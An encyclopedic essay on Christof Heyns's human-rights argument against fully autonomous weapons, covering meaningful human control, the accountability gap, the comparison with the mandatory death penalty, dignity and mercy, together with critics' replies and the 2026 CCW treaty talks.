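# Christof Heyns's Human Dignity Argument against Autonomous Weapons

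## Who Heyns was and the two questions he asked

Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Christof Heyns (1959–2021), a South African human rights lawyer, argued that no such weapon should kill people unless humans keep real control over the attack. He believed this even of a weapon that chooses its targets better than soldiers do, so his argument differs from the more common objection that machines will make too many mistakes. He based it on the human rights to life and dignity.

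Heyns spent most of his career at the University of Pretoria. *Christof Heyns (1959–2021)* (Bradlow and Viljoen, 2021) describes how he helped found its Centre for Human Rights under apartheid and later became dean of law. From 2010 to 2016 he was the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, an independent expert who reports to the UN Human Rights Council on unlawful killings. He then served on the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, until 2020. In 2015 he also worked with the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights on its General Comment on the right to life, according to Thomas Probert's tribute on the University of Pretoria website.

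### From a pause to a ban

Heyns first took up the subject at length as Special Rapporteur. Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, urged every state to declare a national moratorium on testing, producing, transferring and using what he then called "lethal autonomous robotics". The moratoria were to last until states had agreed on an international framework. He presented the report to the Human Rights Council on 30 May 2013, and Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* describes the debate that followed as the first time states discussed fully autonomous weapons in an international forum. (Article 36 is a British disarmament group.)

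At that stage he was asking for time, and told the trade site Army Technology in an early interview that it was "too early to say it should be an illegal weapon". By 2017 he wanted a ban, but only on fully autonomous weapons, his term for autonomous weapons used without meaningful human control. Other autonomous weapons would remain lawful. He attributed the change to progress in the debate. States had met to discuss the subject every year since 2014, and scientists and lawyers had examined it thoroughly.

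Heyns's verdict changed more than his reasons did. In 2013 he had already raised the possibility that letting machines decide whom to kill is inherently wrong, and said that if it is, no level of technical competence could justify using them. By 2017 he had concluded that it is inherently wrong.

Three academic texts came in between or at the end of that period:

- Heyns (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, wrote the opening chapter of a volume that Nehal Bhuta and colleagues edited. It deals with both war and policing, and with force that injures as well as force that kills.
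- Heyns (2016), in *Human rights and the use of autonomous weapons systems (AWS) during domestic law enforcement*, turned to the police. The article grew out of a talk to diplomats in Geneva in May 2014. Its conclusion is that fully autonomous weapons should have no role in law enforcement. The case there is stronger than in war, Heyns thought, because police officers have a duty to protect the public and because the human rights rules on force call for more personal judgement.
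- Heyns, in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), confined himself to war and brought in African human rights law. He wrote that the article develops the 2013 report and both texts of 2016, so it is the fullest statement of the argument.

Both the chapter and the 2017 article discuss people's growing absence from the use of force. For most of history, the person who used force against another was present and decided to use it. The operator of an armed drone may be on another continent, but a human being still decides when to fire. Heyns argued that with autonomous weapons people become "psychologically absent" as well, and he wrote in the 2017 article that the weapon may become the warrior, because a computer decides when to use force and against whom.

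### The terms of the argument

Heyns distinguished autonomous machines from automatic ones. An automatic machine, such as a household appliance, works in an orderly setting and responds predictably. An autonomous machine works in an open setting and may do things nobody foresaw, either because it learns from experience or because nobody can program in advance for everything that happens in a war. In 2013 Heyns believed no army had yet deployed a robot with full lethal autonomy, but he listed several partial cases. Israel's Harpy finds and destroys radar transmitters on its own. The American Phalanx system shoots down missiles that approach a ship. Guard robots on the border between North and South Korea had human operators and an "automatic mode".

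International humanitarian law governs how armies fight. Two of its rules matter most here. The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell fighters from civilians and to direct attacks only at fighters and military objects. It also protects soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if its expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, so some civilian deaths are lawful. A lawful target is a person an army may legally attack directly, such as an enemy combatant.

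The right to life forbids only arbitrary deprivation of life, which means killing in breach of international law. In wartime, the rules just described largely determine whether a killing is arbitrary. The right also includes a procedural requirement that someone answer for any unlawful killing. Human dignity is the worth of each person, which forbids treating anyone as a mere object.

Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" to the debate. An attack is under such control when people exercise enough judgement over it to be the real decision-makers, and can be held responsible for it. An autonomous weapon can meet this condition. Heyns reasoned that an officer who sends one into an area with no civilians has already distinguished civilians from combatants by choosing the place. He admitted that great uncertainty remained about how much control is enough.

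### "Can they do it?"

Heyns divided the debate into two questions. One of them, "can they do it?", is about results. He used "proper targeting" to mean targeting that follows the law of war at least as well as human targeting does. Machines could meet this standard and still make mistakes, since soldiers make them too. He suggested adapting the Turing test, which a computer passes if a questioner cannot tell its answers from a person's. In his version, experts would look at the outcomes of attacks and try to tell which attacks a machine had carried out.

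Heyns thought a machine would have difficulty telling combatants from civilians, as the rule of distinction requires. A man with a gun may be a fighter, a policeman or a hunter. In an insurgency, often only a person's conduct shows that he is fighting, and interpreting that conduct requires understanding the situation. But Heyns also gave an example that favours the robot. A soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is a combatant may shoot at once out of fear. A robot has no life to protect, so it can move closer and fire only if the stranger fires first. Heyns accepted that this difference could save a great number of lives over many such encounters.

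Proportionality troubled him more. The value of a target changes over the course of the war, and military lawyers explain the rule with notions like "common sense" and "good faith". Heyns found it hard to see how anyone could translate these into a computer program, now or in the future. His doubt is weaker than it seems because it assumes that a programmer must write the standard down, whereas a system could learn from examples of human judgement. Such a system may still judge badly, and learning brings back the unpredictability that worried Heyns.

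The rule of precaution also requires attackers to take all feasible steps to limit civilian casualties. Heyns thought machines might do rather well at this because they can hover over a target and calculate the safest angle of attack. But they might do worse when something unexpected happens and the attack should be called off.

Heyns concluded that autonomous weapons could satisfy distinction in limited settings and proportionality in fewer, but he expected the number of cases in which machines comply to grow. He called human compliance with the law "appallingly low" and agreed that machines might avoid atrocities that soldiers commit from fear, fatigue or revenge. Although he argued for a ban, he allowed that commanders might one day have a duty to use the better technology.

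Although Heyns said that machines should be compared with human beings, he also wanted them to face closer scrutiny than the average soldier. He argued that greater control brings greater responsibility, and that the people who judge soldiers are usually other soldiers, who tend to be lenient. A defender of the weapons could reply that a stricter standard might rule out a machine that already kills fewer civilians than the troops it would replace.

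### The accountability gap

Even an accurate weapon will sometimes hit the wrong person, and the right to life then requires that somebody answer for it. A robot cannot, because it is not a moral agent and jailing it would achieve nothing. In the 2013 report, Heyns considered the people who might be held responsible instead and found a difficulty with each. Commanders are liable for subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of them and did not act, but a commander may not understand the software well enough to predict what it will do. Manufacturers might owe damages under product liability law, but the victims would have to sue from a foreign country, often without money. Programmers each write a small part of a system that perhaps no single person understands. If none of these people can fairly be held responsible, nobody is, and this is what Heyns meant by an accountability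 gap.

In 2013 Heyns treated the gap in responsibility as one that lawyers might close. States could assign responsibility before a weapon is used, divide it among several people, amend the rules on command, or require recording devices and a review of the footage after every killing. He also noted that a robot's digital trail could make its actions easier to examine than a soldier's.

By 2017 he had tied the problem to control, arguing that people are responsible for what they control, so without meaningful human control it is "hard to see how there can be responsibility". He also described control and accountability as two sides of one coin, which makes the gap partly a matter of definition. If a commander can fairly answer for what a weapon did, Heyns would tend to count the weapon as under meaningful human control, and his objection would not apply. The real disagreement is then about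 how often a commander who only switched the weapon on can fairly answer for the outcome.

### "Should they do it?"

Many participants in the debate see no reason for a special prohibition if machines can target properly and lawyers can repair accountability. Heyns called objections based on targeting and accountability pragmatic, because they lapse once the technology and the law improve. He went further and asked whether machines should hold the power of life and death over human beings at all, even if they target well.

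Suppose a fully autonomous weapon correctly identifies and kills an enemy soldier in open battle. The attack is lawful, no civilian dies, and there is no mistake to explain. The case has none of the problems that "can they do it?" might reveal, so if the killing is still wrong, it is wrong because a computer made the decision. This is why lawful targets are so important to Heyns, though they attract little sympathy in most discussions of these weapons. The question of whether a computer should make that decision also applies to civilians who have lost their protection by taking up arms, and to bystanders whose deaths the rule of proportionality permits.

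Heyns answered the objection that the soldier dies either way by arguing that permission to kill someone is not permission to have a fully autonomous machine do it. Existing law gives him some support, since it prohibits certain weapons because they cause needless suffering, and it protects even soldiers, whom an enemy may lawfully kill by other means. But the parallel is incomplete, because poison gas makes a death worse for the person who dies, while a missile does the same harm to a body whoever or whatever launched it. Heyns conceded in a footnote that the method of death stays the same and only the decision-maker differs. He therefore needed a separate reason why the decision-maker matters, and he gave two. The first, based on the right to life, was that a killing without human deliberation is arbitrary, and the second was based on dignity.

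### Treaty talks in late 2026

Governments have not adopted the ban that Heyns wanted. Their main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Before the treaty's Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons, but the proposal failed. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that on 21 November the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment that it will be binding. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a more detailed account, though a partisan one, as Løvold works for Lex International, a group that favours a treaty. He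 writes that a clear majority had backed negotiations on a binding protocol early in the week. Russia objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone from the text by half past three on the last morning. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) also attributes the outcome to Russia's refusal of formal negotiations.

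## Why Heyns calls killing without a human decision arbitrary

Heyns's argument from the right to life has four steps:

1. Nobody may use lethal force unless a person has applied their mind to the decision.
2. Humans therefore have no power to kill without deliberating, and nobody can delegate a power they do not have.
3. A fully autonomous weapon kills without human deliberation.
4. Killing someone with such a weapon is therefore an arbitrary deprivation of life, even if that person is a lawful target.

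Heyns took the demand for deliberation from the philosopher Peter Asaro, who argued in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012) that the law of war implicitly requires a human being to deliberate before using lethal force. No treaty states this requirement. Asaro inferred it because the rules are addressed to human agents, who have to interpret a situation at several levels before they can call anyone a legitimate target.

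A commander can delegate only the authority he has, and on Asaro's view nobody has authority to kill without thinking about it. If Asaro is right, a commander cannot pass the decision to kill to a machine as a general passes decisions to a lieutenant. This argument assumes that the machine receives a decision. A gunner who sets a time fuse delegates nothing to the fuse. If an autonomous weapon is just a very elaborate fuse, the person who activated it made the decision and delegated nothing.

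### What "arbitrary" means in war

The last step is the most open to legal challenge, because Heyns accepted that the law of war determines which killings in war are arbitrary. *Killed by Robot or Human* (Perišić 2025) applies the same test to deaths from particular weapons. Heyns therefore needs a rule in the law of war that an autonomous weapon would break even when it kills a lawful target. The only one he offers is the implicit rule that Asaro argues for.

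Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), two international lawyers who share Heyns's conclusion, looked for such a rule in *Programmed to Obey* and found no explicit one. They then considered whether general principles could supply it. The Martens clause, which is more than a century old and which Heyns also cited, applies "the laws of humanity" to cases that treaties don't cover. They thought it might support a requirement of human control, but they saw two dangers. States may ignore duties that lawyers derive from principles, as they largely did when the International Committee of the Red Cross tried to derive a duty to use the least harmful means against some fighters. And if lawyers can stretch the principle of humanity, they can also stretch military necessity, with worse results for civilians.

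They would prefer a new treaty rule, but without one they would rely on human rights law. They reason that the law of war neither requires nor rejects human control, so human rights law can fill the gap without contradicting the law of war, as some scholars think it does for privacy and data protection in wartime. They admit that states may not accept this.

Heyns could have drawn a wider meaning of "arbitrary" from human rights law than the one he used. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) points out that the negotiators of the main treaty on civil and political rights meant the word to cover unjust killings as well as illegal ones. In its General Comment 36 on the right to life, the UN Human Rights Committee lists injustice and a lack of predictability among the things that can make a killing arbitrary. A killing could then be arbitrary even if it complied with the law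 of war. But the committee, which included Heyns when it adopted the comment, stopped short of his conclusion. It wrote that autonomous weapons lacking human compassion and judgement raise "difficult legal and ethical questions", and that states should not use them unless it is established that their use conforms with the right to life.

### Deciding before the facts are in

Heyns supported the demand for deliberation by arguing that it matters when the decision to kill is made. Human rights law requires police to leave that decision until the last possible moment, when no other way of saving a life remains. The law of war is looser, but Heyns thought timing still mattered there, because war is supposed to be a temporary emergency. When a soldier who is present decides on the spot that someone must die, that decision is some evidence that the emergency is real. People who write targeting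 software or switch on a fully autonomous weapon decide on deaths in advance, based on hypothetical cases. They cannot know what the situation will be when the weapon fires.

He added that these people take no risk themselves, and suggested that perhaps only those who accept risk may impose it on others. This point can add little support to his argument, because it also counts against drone pilots, and Heyns did not want to ban armed drones.

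His main analogy is the mandatory death penalty. Some legislatures have required judges to impose it on everyone who meets certain criteria, such as conviction for a particular crime. The UN Human Rights Committee, considering an individual's complaint (communication 806/1998), found that such a law violates the right to life. Heyns concluded that if a state executes people at all, a judge must look at the particular case and find that no other punishment is adequate, and that a legislature cannot decide this beforehand for a whole class of people. He thought the programmer of an autonomous weapon was in the same position as the legislature. He made the same objection to hypothetical arguments for torture and to a German law on hijacked aircraft.

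The analogy is good on timing, but the cases differ in two ways. First, a convicted prisoner is in custody, and the state has other punishments available and plenty of time to choose one, whereas an army generally has no duty to look for an alternative before it attacks enemy soldiers. Second, the mandatory sentence follows from a few fixed facts, while an autonomous weapon may respond to many details at the moment of attack. In that respect the weapon is more like a computer that passes sentence after reading the case file than like the statute.

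Heyns discussed that computer as well. He imagined software whose rulings lawyers could not tell apart from those of human judges, and thought people would still deny that it could dispense justice. Judges may consult computers, but they have to make the value judgements themselves. No regime, he wrote, however authoritarian, would leave a death sentence to a machine. (He did not extend this to every machine whose choices can kill. A self-driving car may have to choose whom to hit, but its makers design it to avoid harm, and a weapon's makers design it to inflict harm.)

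Heyns needs both comparisons because the ruling on the death penalty shows only that someone must consider the individual case, not that a human must. The comparison with judges is meant to show that it must be a human, and Heyns's evidence is that hardly anyone seriously favours computer judges. But people may reject computer judges for several reasons, including doubts about their accuracy, and they may change their minds. The cases also differ because a defendant gets a hearing, while an enemy soldier doesn't get one even from a human rifleman. Heyns conceded part of this, acknowledging that a soldier is responding to an emergency and a court is not.

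A critic could also object that computers treat like cases alike, so letting them decide might seem the surest way to avoid arbitrary killing. Heyns replied that war hardly ever produces the same situation twice, that learning machines may come to behave differently from one another, and that consistency is not good in itself, since genocide is consistent. The first two replies depend on how well machines perform, so they weaken as machines improve, but Heyns meant his argument to hold even for machines that target well.

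### Killing by category

Heyns acknowledged that the law of war lets commanders target whole categories of people because of their status or conduct, without showing that any individual poses an immediate threat. This is a problem for the first step of his argument. Soldiers asleep in their barracks are lawful targets because they are soldiers. An artillery crew shelling a trench kills people it never sees. Someone who lays a mine may kill a soldier who had not yet enlisted at the time. If these deaths are not arbitrary, then killing a person whom nobody has individually considered is not arbitrary in itself. An autonomous weapon with good sensors might even collect more information about its target than the gunners had about theirs.

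Heyns replies that deliberation must occur "somewhere in the decision-making loop" that leads to an attack, but need not accompany every shot. Someone has to take the time to conclude, as far as possible, that force is necessary in this case, and sign off on it. The abstract of Asaro's 2012 article is stricter, describing a duty to have humans determine whether lethal force is legitimate "in each and every case". If a "case" means one person, this duty rules out most artillery.

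If a "case" means an attack, the demand is much closer to existing law. Nash (2014), in *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 15 May 2014*, told diplomats on behalf of Article 36 that the law of war already obliges human commanders to make deliberate, case-by-case judgements about individual attacks. Proportionality does work this way, because a commander has to judge the attack as a whole. This gives Heyns a fair answer on artillery, since an officer considered the barrage even though nobody considered each man in the trench.

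Mines are a harder case for Heyns. The person who lays one thinks about a field and a purpose, and the mine may explode years later. Heyns mentioned anti-personnel mines only to argue that a ban is right because the risk of abuse is so high, even though someone could conceivably use one lawfully in a particular case. If a lack of deliberation were enough to make a killing arbitrary, and laying a mine did not count as deliberating, he could have objected to mines on that ground and would have had no reason to grant that any use could be lawful. By granting this, he implied that the minelayer's thinking can be enough. It is then hard to see why the thinking of an officer who activates an autonomous weapon should count for less.

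### Is any weapon fully autonomous?

People design, program and activate every weapon, so some human thought is always involved. Heyns took a broad view of what could count as a human decision. An officer could make one by picking an area without civilians. In his view, a programmer who gives facial-recognition software a particular face has also already distinguished the target, provided the attack follows soon enough. He could even foresee humans having sufficient control when they had only written the original program, as long as they could override the machine and had time to do so.

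Suppose an army releases a weapon over a whole province for a month with instructions to attack anyone who fits a general description of the enemy, and nobody can follow what it does quickly enough to stop it. The officer who switched it on could not have known whom it would encounter or in what circumstances. On any reasonable reading, that weapon is fully autonomous. But it differs from the weapons Heyns would permit only in distance, time and vagueness, which are all matters of degree. He agreed that closeness in space and time is crucial but gave no threshold. His objection to deciding in advance also has to become a matter of degree. Anyone who activates an autonomous weapon does so before knowing exactly what it will find, so the objection, taken strictly, would also condemn the weapons he allowed.

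Heyns's most detailed example shows roughly which uses of autonomous weapons he would accept. An important enemy commander is in a building with civilians and with computers that hold his organisation's plans. Destroying the building from the air may be lawful, depending on the commander's value and the number of civilians. An autonomous weapon might instead enter, find the commander and attack only him, sparing the civilians and the computers. Heyns thought this could count as meaningful human control, because a human chose the specific target, the space is confined, and the weapon is set to strike soon after its release. Even so, he would have given up the weapon if armies were likely to misuse it in situations where human control was weaker.

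Shany and Shereshevsky would probably judge the same weapon differently. They use "meaningful human control" narrowly, to mean that a person can intervene in the targeting decision at some point during the engagement. If nobody can call the weapon off once it is inside the building, it is not under meaningful human control in their sense, even if the officer deliberated carefully before choosing the target and the building.

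They also doubt that the appeal to human reflection can distinguish killing by machines from ordinary killing. If programmers build a weapon that carries out a lawful attack on a legitimate target, it is unclear how their decision differs morally from a soldier's. The difference is even less clear if the soldier is firing at coordinates supplied by a distant headquarters, which may itself have used AI to find them.

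Shany and Shereshevsky base their own argument on the soldier's freedom to choose, because the law of war permits soldiers to kill enemy combatants but never requires them to. They cite George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War, in which Orwell could legally have shot an enemy who was running along a trench holding up his trousers, but did not feel like it. In their view, a soldier can hold back on a whim. Heyns asked for more, since he wanted someone to reflect on whether the killing was necessary.

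This version handles killing by category better, because the law can make a whole army a lawful target and still leave each attacking soldier free to spare the man in front of him. But it has difficulty with older weapons, since a shell in flight or a minefield cannot spare anyone. The gunners' freedom not to fire does not resolve this, because the officer who activated the autonomous weapon was equally free not to activate it, and Shany and Shereshevsky's definition excludes such choices.

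They also accept that a very large reduction in suffering could outweigh the need for human control, and that a machine that learned to show restraint as people do would weaken their case. They value the formal ability to choose, even if a soldier nearly always follows a computer's advice. Heyns was more demanding. He wanted people to have a real power to override, which they lack if everything happens too fast for them to use it.

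Perišić considers human control an appropriate tool for reconciling people who think killing by machine violates dignity with people who think war violates it anyway. She thinks proper control could answer the complaint that machines lack moral agency. But states do not agree on what "human control" means, and the United States speaks of "appropriate human judgment" instead. People also tend to trust a machine over their own judgment, and the data may arrive too fast for them to judge at all. She cites the American Patriot anti-missile system, which was involved in a friendly-fire incident in Iraq in 2003, as evidence that operators can fail to manage weapons with autonomous features.

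Perišić concludes that control at the programming stage is not enough and that a human must always be in a position to approve or reject a targeting decision. If a person has to approve each attack, the weapon no longer attacks without further human intervention, so it is not autonomous, and she has ruled out far more than Heyns did. If the chance to reject an attack is enough, autonomous weapons are still allowed, but the supervisor may simply trust the machine or have only two seconds to object. States could agree to "meaningful human control" while disagreeing about which of these it requires, and the dispute over dignity would then continue as a dispute over what "meaningful" means.

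### Why the case is stronger against police use

Most of the trouble with Heyns's first step comes from the law of war's permission to kill by category, which the police do not have. Geneva Academy's *Defending the Boundary* contrasts the scope for "categorical killing" under the law of war with the duty under human rights law to judge each use of force individually. A police officer may shoot someone only because of what that person is doing, and only if nothing less will protect life. Considering the individual case is therefore a settled legal requirement in policing, and Heyns does not have to infer it from the structure of the rules. The death-penalty analogy also fits policing better, because human rights law governs both executions and police killings.

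It is still disputed whether the one who considers the case must be human. In his 2016 article on policing, Heyns argues that a human is needed because the human rights rules on force require personal judgement. His other reason is that the police have a duty to protect the public, which includes the suspect. War is different, because a soldier owes no comparable protection to an enemy who is still fighting.

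Heyns also worried about police using weapons that a human operates from a distance. Common Dreams (2014) reports that in a speech to the UN General Assembly that October, he questioned whether the law should allow police to use remote-controlled weapons as readily as armies. He thought that because officers would be less personally involved, it was unclear who would answer for mistakes. He also warned in his report that labels such as "less lethal", which covers rubber bullets and tear gas, may lead officials to stop asking whether they are using more force than they need.

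Human Rights Watch uses a three-part test for arbitrary killing by the police. Force must be necessary and proportionate to the threat, and lethal force must be a last resort to protect life. Human Rights Watch expects autonomous weapons to have serious trouble with each part. A machine may misread a tone of voice or a facial expression and see a threat where there is none, and a frightened person may behave oddly because a machine is confronting them. Judging how much force a threat justifies takes more than calculation. A good officer also tries to talk the person down before shooting, and Human Rights Watch thinks a machine is unlikely to do this as well as a human.

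For war, it replaces this test with the rules on distinction and proportionality, and again doubts that machines could follow them. It cites software that already helps armies find targets from mobile phone data, even though phone mast signals cannot give a precise location or show for certain who is carrying the phone.

Nearly all of these objections are of the "can they do it?" kind. Human Rights Watch calls a killing arbitrary because the machine would probably get the decision wrong, whereas Heyns called it arbitrary because a machine made the decision. If a police robot could read people and calm them down better than officers do, this test would give little reason to object to it, and Human Rights Watch would have to rely on its separate argument from dignity. Heyns's argument would be unaffected, and its weak point would still be the claim that only a human can give the case the consideration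 it is due.

UN bodies have gone as far as Heyns wanted on one police use of autonomous weapons, the policing of assemblies. In a February 2016 report on public assemblies, he and Maina Kiai, another UN special rapporteur, called for a ban on autonomous weapons that require no meaningful human control, and wrote that officers must stay personally in control of the release of force. In its General Comment 37 of 2020, the UN Human Rights Committee similarly stated that police must never use fully autonomous weapons that can apply lethal force against people at an assembly. The committee's position on war is still the conditional warning in General Comment 36.

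## Why Heyns says machine killing treats people as objects

Heyns thought that the demand for human deliberation protects dignity, which he considered deeper than biological survival. An army may lawfully kill an enemy soldier, but that soldier keeps his other rights, including the right to dignity. Heyns claimed that a fully autonomous weapon violates this right by turning its target into an object, taking away the target's hope of mercy, making death worse, and depriving its users of moral choice. These four claims concern different people, and some are much stronger than others.

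The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?* (2016), calls dignity an open concept, which allows fierce opponents to agree on a text while interpreting it differently. Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, reports his complaint that people inflate the term by applying it to the whole human species, although only individuals have dignity, or by using it for anything immoral or just to express disgust. Zając (2020), in *No Right To Mercy*, derives a test from this complaint: anyone who alleges a violation of dignity should be able to name the victim, the wrong, and how the weapon causes it.

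### The target becomes an object

Heyns started from Kant's idea that nobody should treat a person as a merely useful thing, as slave owners do, or as a worthless one, as perpetrators of massacres do. He argued that an autonomous weapon reduces people to the zeros and ones of its code, and its target to "an object that has to be destroyed". He thought this was even clearer for bystanders killed in the attack.

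Renic and Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), explain how this works in a weapon that relies on image recognition. Engineers train a neural network on labelled pictures, stored as numbers for the brightness and colour of each pixel. The network learns which patterns go with a label such as "enemy", then labels new images with a percentage of confidence. The weapon attacks once a value passes a threshold. The target dies because of a statistical resemblance that may have little to do with what he is doing or intends.

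But ordinary weapons do not respect their victims either, and a person is just as dead when a soldier fires the same missile. Ariadna Pop, a Swiss diplomat with a doctorate in philosophy, made this objection in 2018 on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Kant based dignity on our capacity to govern our actions by universal moral principles. For the sake of argument, Pop based it on something simpler, our ability to make our own choices. On that account, any weapon that kills us violates our dignity.

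Sharkey agrees that autonomous weapons offend dignity but concludes that chemical and nuclear weapons do too, and that on some views all war does. She supports a ban but would not base it on dignity alone. She finds it more convincing to argue that machines cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants. By her account, Birnbacher ties dignity to a short list of basic rights, such as the right not to suffer severe humiliation, and denies that a machine's decision to kill is humiliating in itself. He also leaves soldiers out of the argument because they know what war involves. Zając otherwise builds on Birnbacher but rejects this exclusion, because the law protects soldiers from treachery and needless suffering, so their part in the war does not make every way of killing them acceptable.

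Renic and Schwarz have the best reply to the objection that the victim is equally dead. They accept that two weapons with the same warhead leave the same burnt and torn bodies, but they locate the wrong in the process of targeting. They argue that people should be safe from systems that cannot properly weigh their moral worth. A process can wrong someone even when its result is correct, as when a judge convicts a guilty man by tossing a coin.

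A coin toss, however, is as likely to convict an innocent person as a guilty one. Zając argues that a machine that reliably obeys the law of war must be responding to the facts that matter under that law, such as whether a man is fighting or has given up. He also denies that such a machine treats its target as an object, because it treats him as a threat and stops when he surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight. Nobody gives pests the chance to surrender, so this seems a good answer to Heyns's suggestion, which Pop quotes, that "death by algorithm" treats people like "pests or objects".

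The remaining objection is that a machine has no idea what a person is, however accurately it sorts people. Renic and Schwarz rely heavily on this, but the history they recount shows that people can kill in much the same way. American commanders in Vietnam measured success by counting bodies, which encouraged troops to treat almost any Vietnamese person as an enemy. An intelligence source said of the American drone programme that a target became "just a 'selector' to an analyst". Renic and Schwarz reply that humans often fall short of the standard, whereas a machine is incapable of meeting it. Heyns likewise admitted that some people don't understand the importance of life, but said that machines by their nature never can.

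One way to test whether capacity matters this much is to consider a sociopathic soldier, a comparison Zając takes from Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser. They think it would be morally problematic to send a known sociopath into combat, even if he were certain to follow every rule. Zając answers that we object because in real life we could never be certain, and that few soldiers act from pure motives anyway. But Heyns's argument is about the victims. It is easier to believe that the army should not have recruited the sociopath than that he violates the dignity of enemy soldiers he kills lawfully, when another soldier killing them would not. If he doesn't, an inability to value life is not enough to make a killing undignified.

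Pop also considers defending the claim with the philosopher Jeremy Waldron's view that human dignity is a high rank, once reserved for nobles and now extended to everyone. Being killed by something of lower rank might then be an insult. Pop objects that viruses and wild animals would also violate our dignity when they kill us, and that someone would have to explain why an intelligent machine must rank below us. Her first objection can be answered, because people send the weapon and nobody sends the virus. But then the insult comes from the people who chose to send a machine, and the machine's inner workings matter only because of what that choice expresses.

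### The target loses the hope of mercy

Heyns wrote that, until now, force in war has had to pass two thresholds. The attack must be lawful, and a human must judge it necessary and warranted in the particular case. An autonomous weapon removes the human judgement, so an attack only has to be lawful. People whom a human might have spared are then killed, at least if the weapon's makers set it to use all the force the law allows.

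Heyns's example is Franz Stigler, a German fighter pilot who met a damaged Allied B-17 bomber in December 1943. The bomber was a lawful target, and shooting it down would have qualified Stigler for the Knight's Cross, a high decoration. Instead, he escorted it to safety so that other German planes would not fire on it. Saxon's (2016) Leiden dissertation, *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, gives an older case from Fredericksburg in December 1862, where Confederate troops repulsed a Union attack and then left the weakened enemy alone. One of their officers later explained that they wanted no more bloodshed. Saxon considers such restraint common.

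Heyns conceded that many targets in modern war have no real chance of appealing to anyone. Still, he thought autonomous weapons would be the first thing to rule out all hope of such an appeal. He saw this as a loss for everyone, because people living under such weapons may stop experiencing the world as a place where they can find mercy.

Zając considers this the only dignity argument that is valid and does not reduce to another kind of argument. But he finds it far too weak to justify a ban, because mercy usually harms someone else. When Confederate troops were fleeing across a bridge during the evacuation of Richmond, General Grant chose not to shell them. His men had to fight the same units over the following week, in some of the most desperate combat of the war. Grant at least knew the strategic situation and had the authority to put his soldiers at risk. A private lacks both that knowledge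 and that authority, so Zając expects mercy by ordinary soldiers to do more harm than good on average.

That estimate assumes that the soldiers are fighting for a just cause. Stigler was fighting for an unjust one when he spared men on the just side. Zając says that soldiers in an unjust war should not be fighting at all, but they do fight, and their mercy does good. A rule about weapons has to cover both sides, so the estimate should also count mercy from soldiers on the unjust side.

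The lawyer Kevin Jon Heller raises another objection in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025). He argues that sparing people whom one may lawfully kill is more likely to dehumanise war than to humanise it. He points to the unintended consequences, and to the biases and negative emotions that accompany compassion in human soldiers. An army cannot have the compassion without them. This is a prediction about results, and it could be correct even if a machine's target does lose something he was entitled to.

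Nobody has a right to mercy, because giving people what they are owed is justice. But Heyns's argument only needs a right to the possibility of mercy, and the law already recognises something similar. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a prisoner sentenced to death may seek a pardon but has no right to receive one. Artillery is again a difficulty for the argument, because gunners cannot see anyone to spare, yet Heyns did not say that artillery violates dignity.

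Some critics think a machine could offer what Heyns wanted. Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, suggests programming it to stop when people throw down their arms. Surrendering to such a machine might even be safer than surrendering to soldiers, who sometimes torture or kill their prisoners. Heller thinks recognising surrender means recognising visible signs such as raised hands. But the law already protects soldiers who surrender. Heyns was concerned with people who may still lawfully be attacked, such as the crew of the bomber Stigler spared, who had not surrendered.

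Child soldiers are the hardest case for Zając, who accepts that they are wholly innocent. He cites the writer Paul Scharre, whose small unit was watching a village when the Taliban used a six-year-old as a spotter. The unit could kill the child, or abandon the mission and risk an attack by a much larger force. They never treated killing the child as a real option. Zając's solution is to give machines stricter instructions wherever children may be fighting. Because none of its own soldiers would be at risk, an army could capture a child or use non-lethal weapons. He adds that machines would soon make child soldiers militarily useless.

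Instructions like these might well save the child, but they would not satisfy Heyns, because nobody would consider this child and decide to let it live. So the dispute is about whether mercy matters mainly because it saves lives, in which case a cautious machine is enough, or because one person chooses to spare another.

### Death by machine is a worse death

Heyns also distinguished a good death from a bad one. He borrowed the surgeon Atul Gawande's idea that a human life is like a story whose ending matters. He wrote that being killed by a machine differs from being killed by humans. He noted that international law prohibits certain methods of execution, such as stoning and beheading, even where it permits the death penalty, and that the law of war protects the dignity of the dead.

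These comparisons don't help Heyns much. Stoning is a worse death because of what it does to the victim, but Heyns conceded that a rocket kills in the same way whether a human or a computer launches it. Saxon points out that the rules on the dead concern what is done to a body, whoever or whatever does it. An international court counted burying corpses in latrine pits as an outrage upon personal dignity, but another tribunal held that murder in itself is not one. The courts were not asked about killing by machines, so their rulings neither support Heyns's claim nor rule it out.

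Heyns answered that people know in advance that a machine may kill them, and that this knowledge affects their dignity while they are alive. According to Sharkey, Birnbacher accepts part of this. Civilians may dread unpredictable, inscrutable weapons that only one side has, and the mental pain could be severe enough to violate their dignity, as torture does. But missiles and remotely piloted drones can cause the same dread. The dread might also fade if machines proved more predictable than soldiers.

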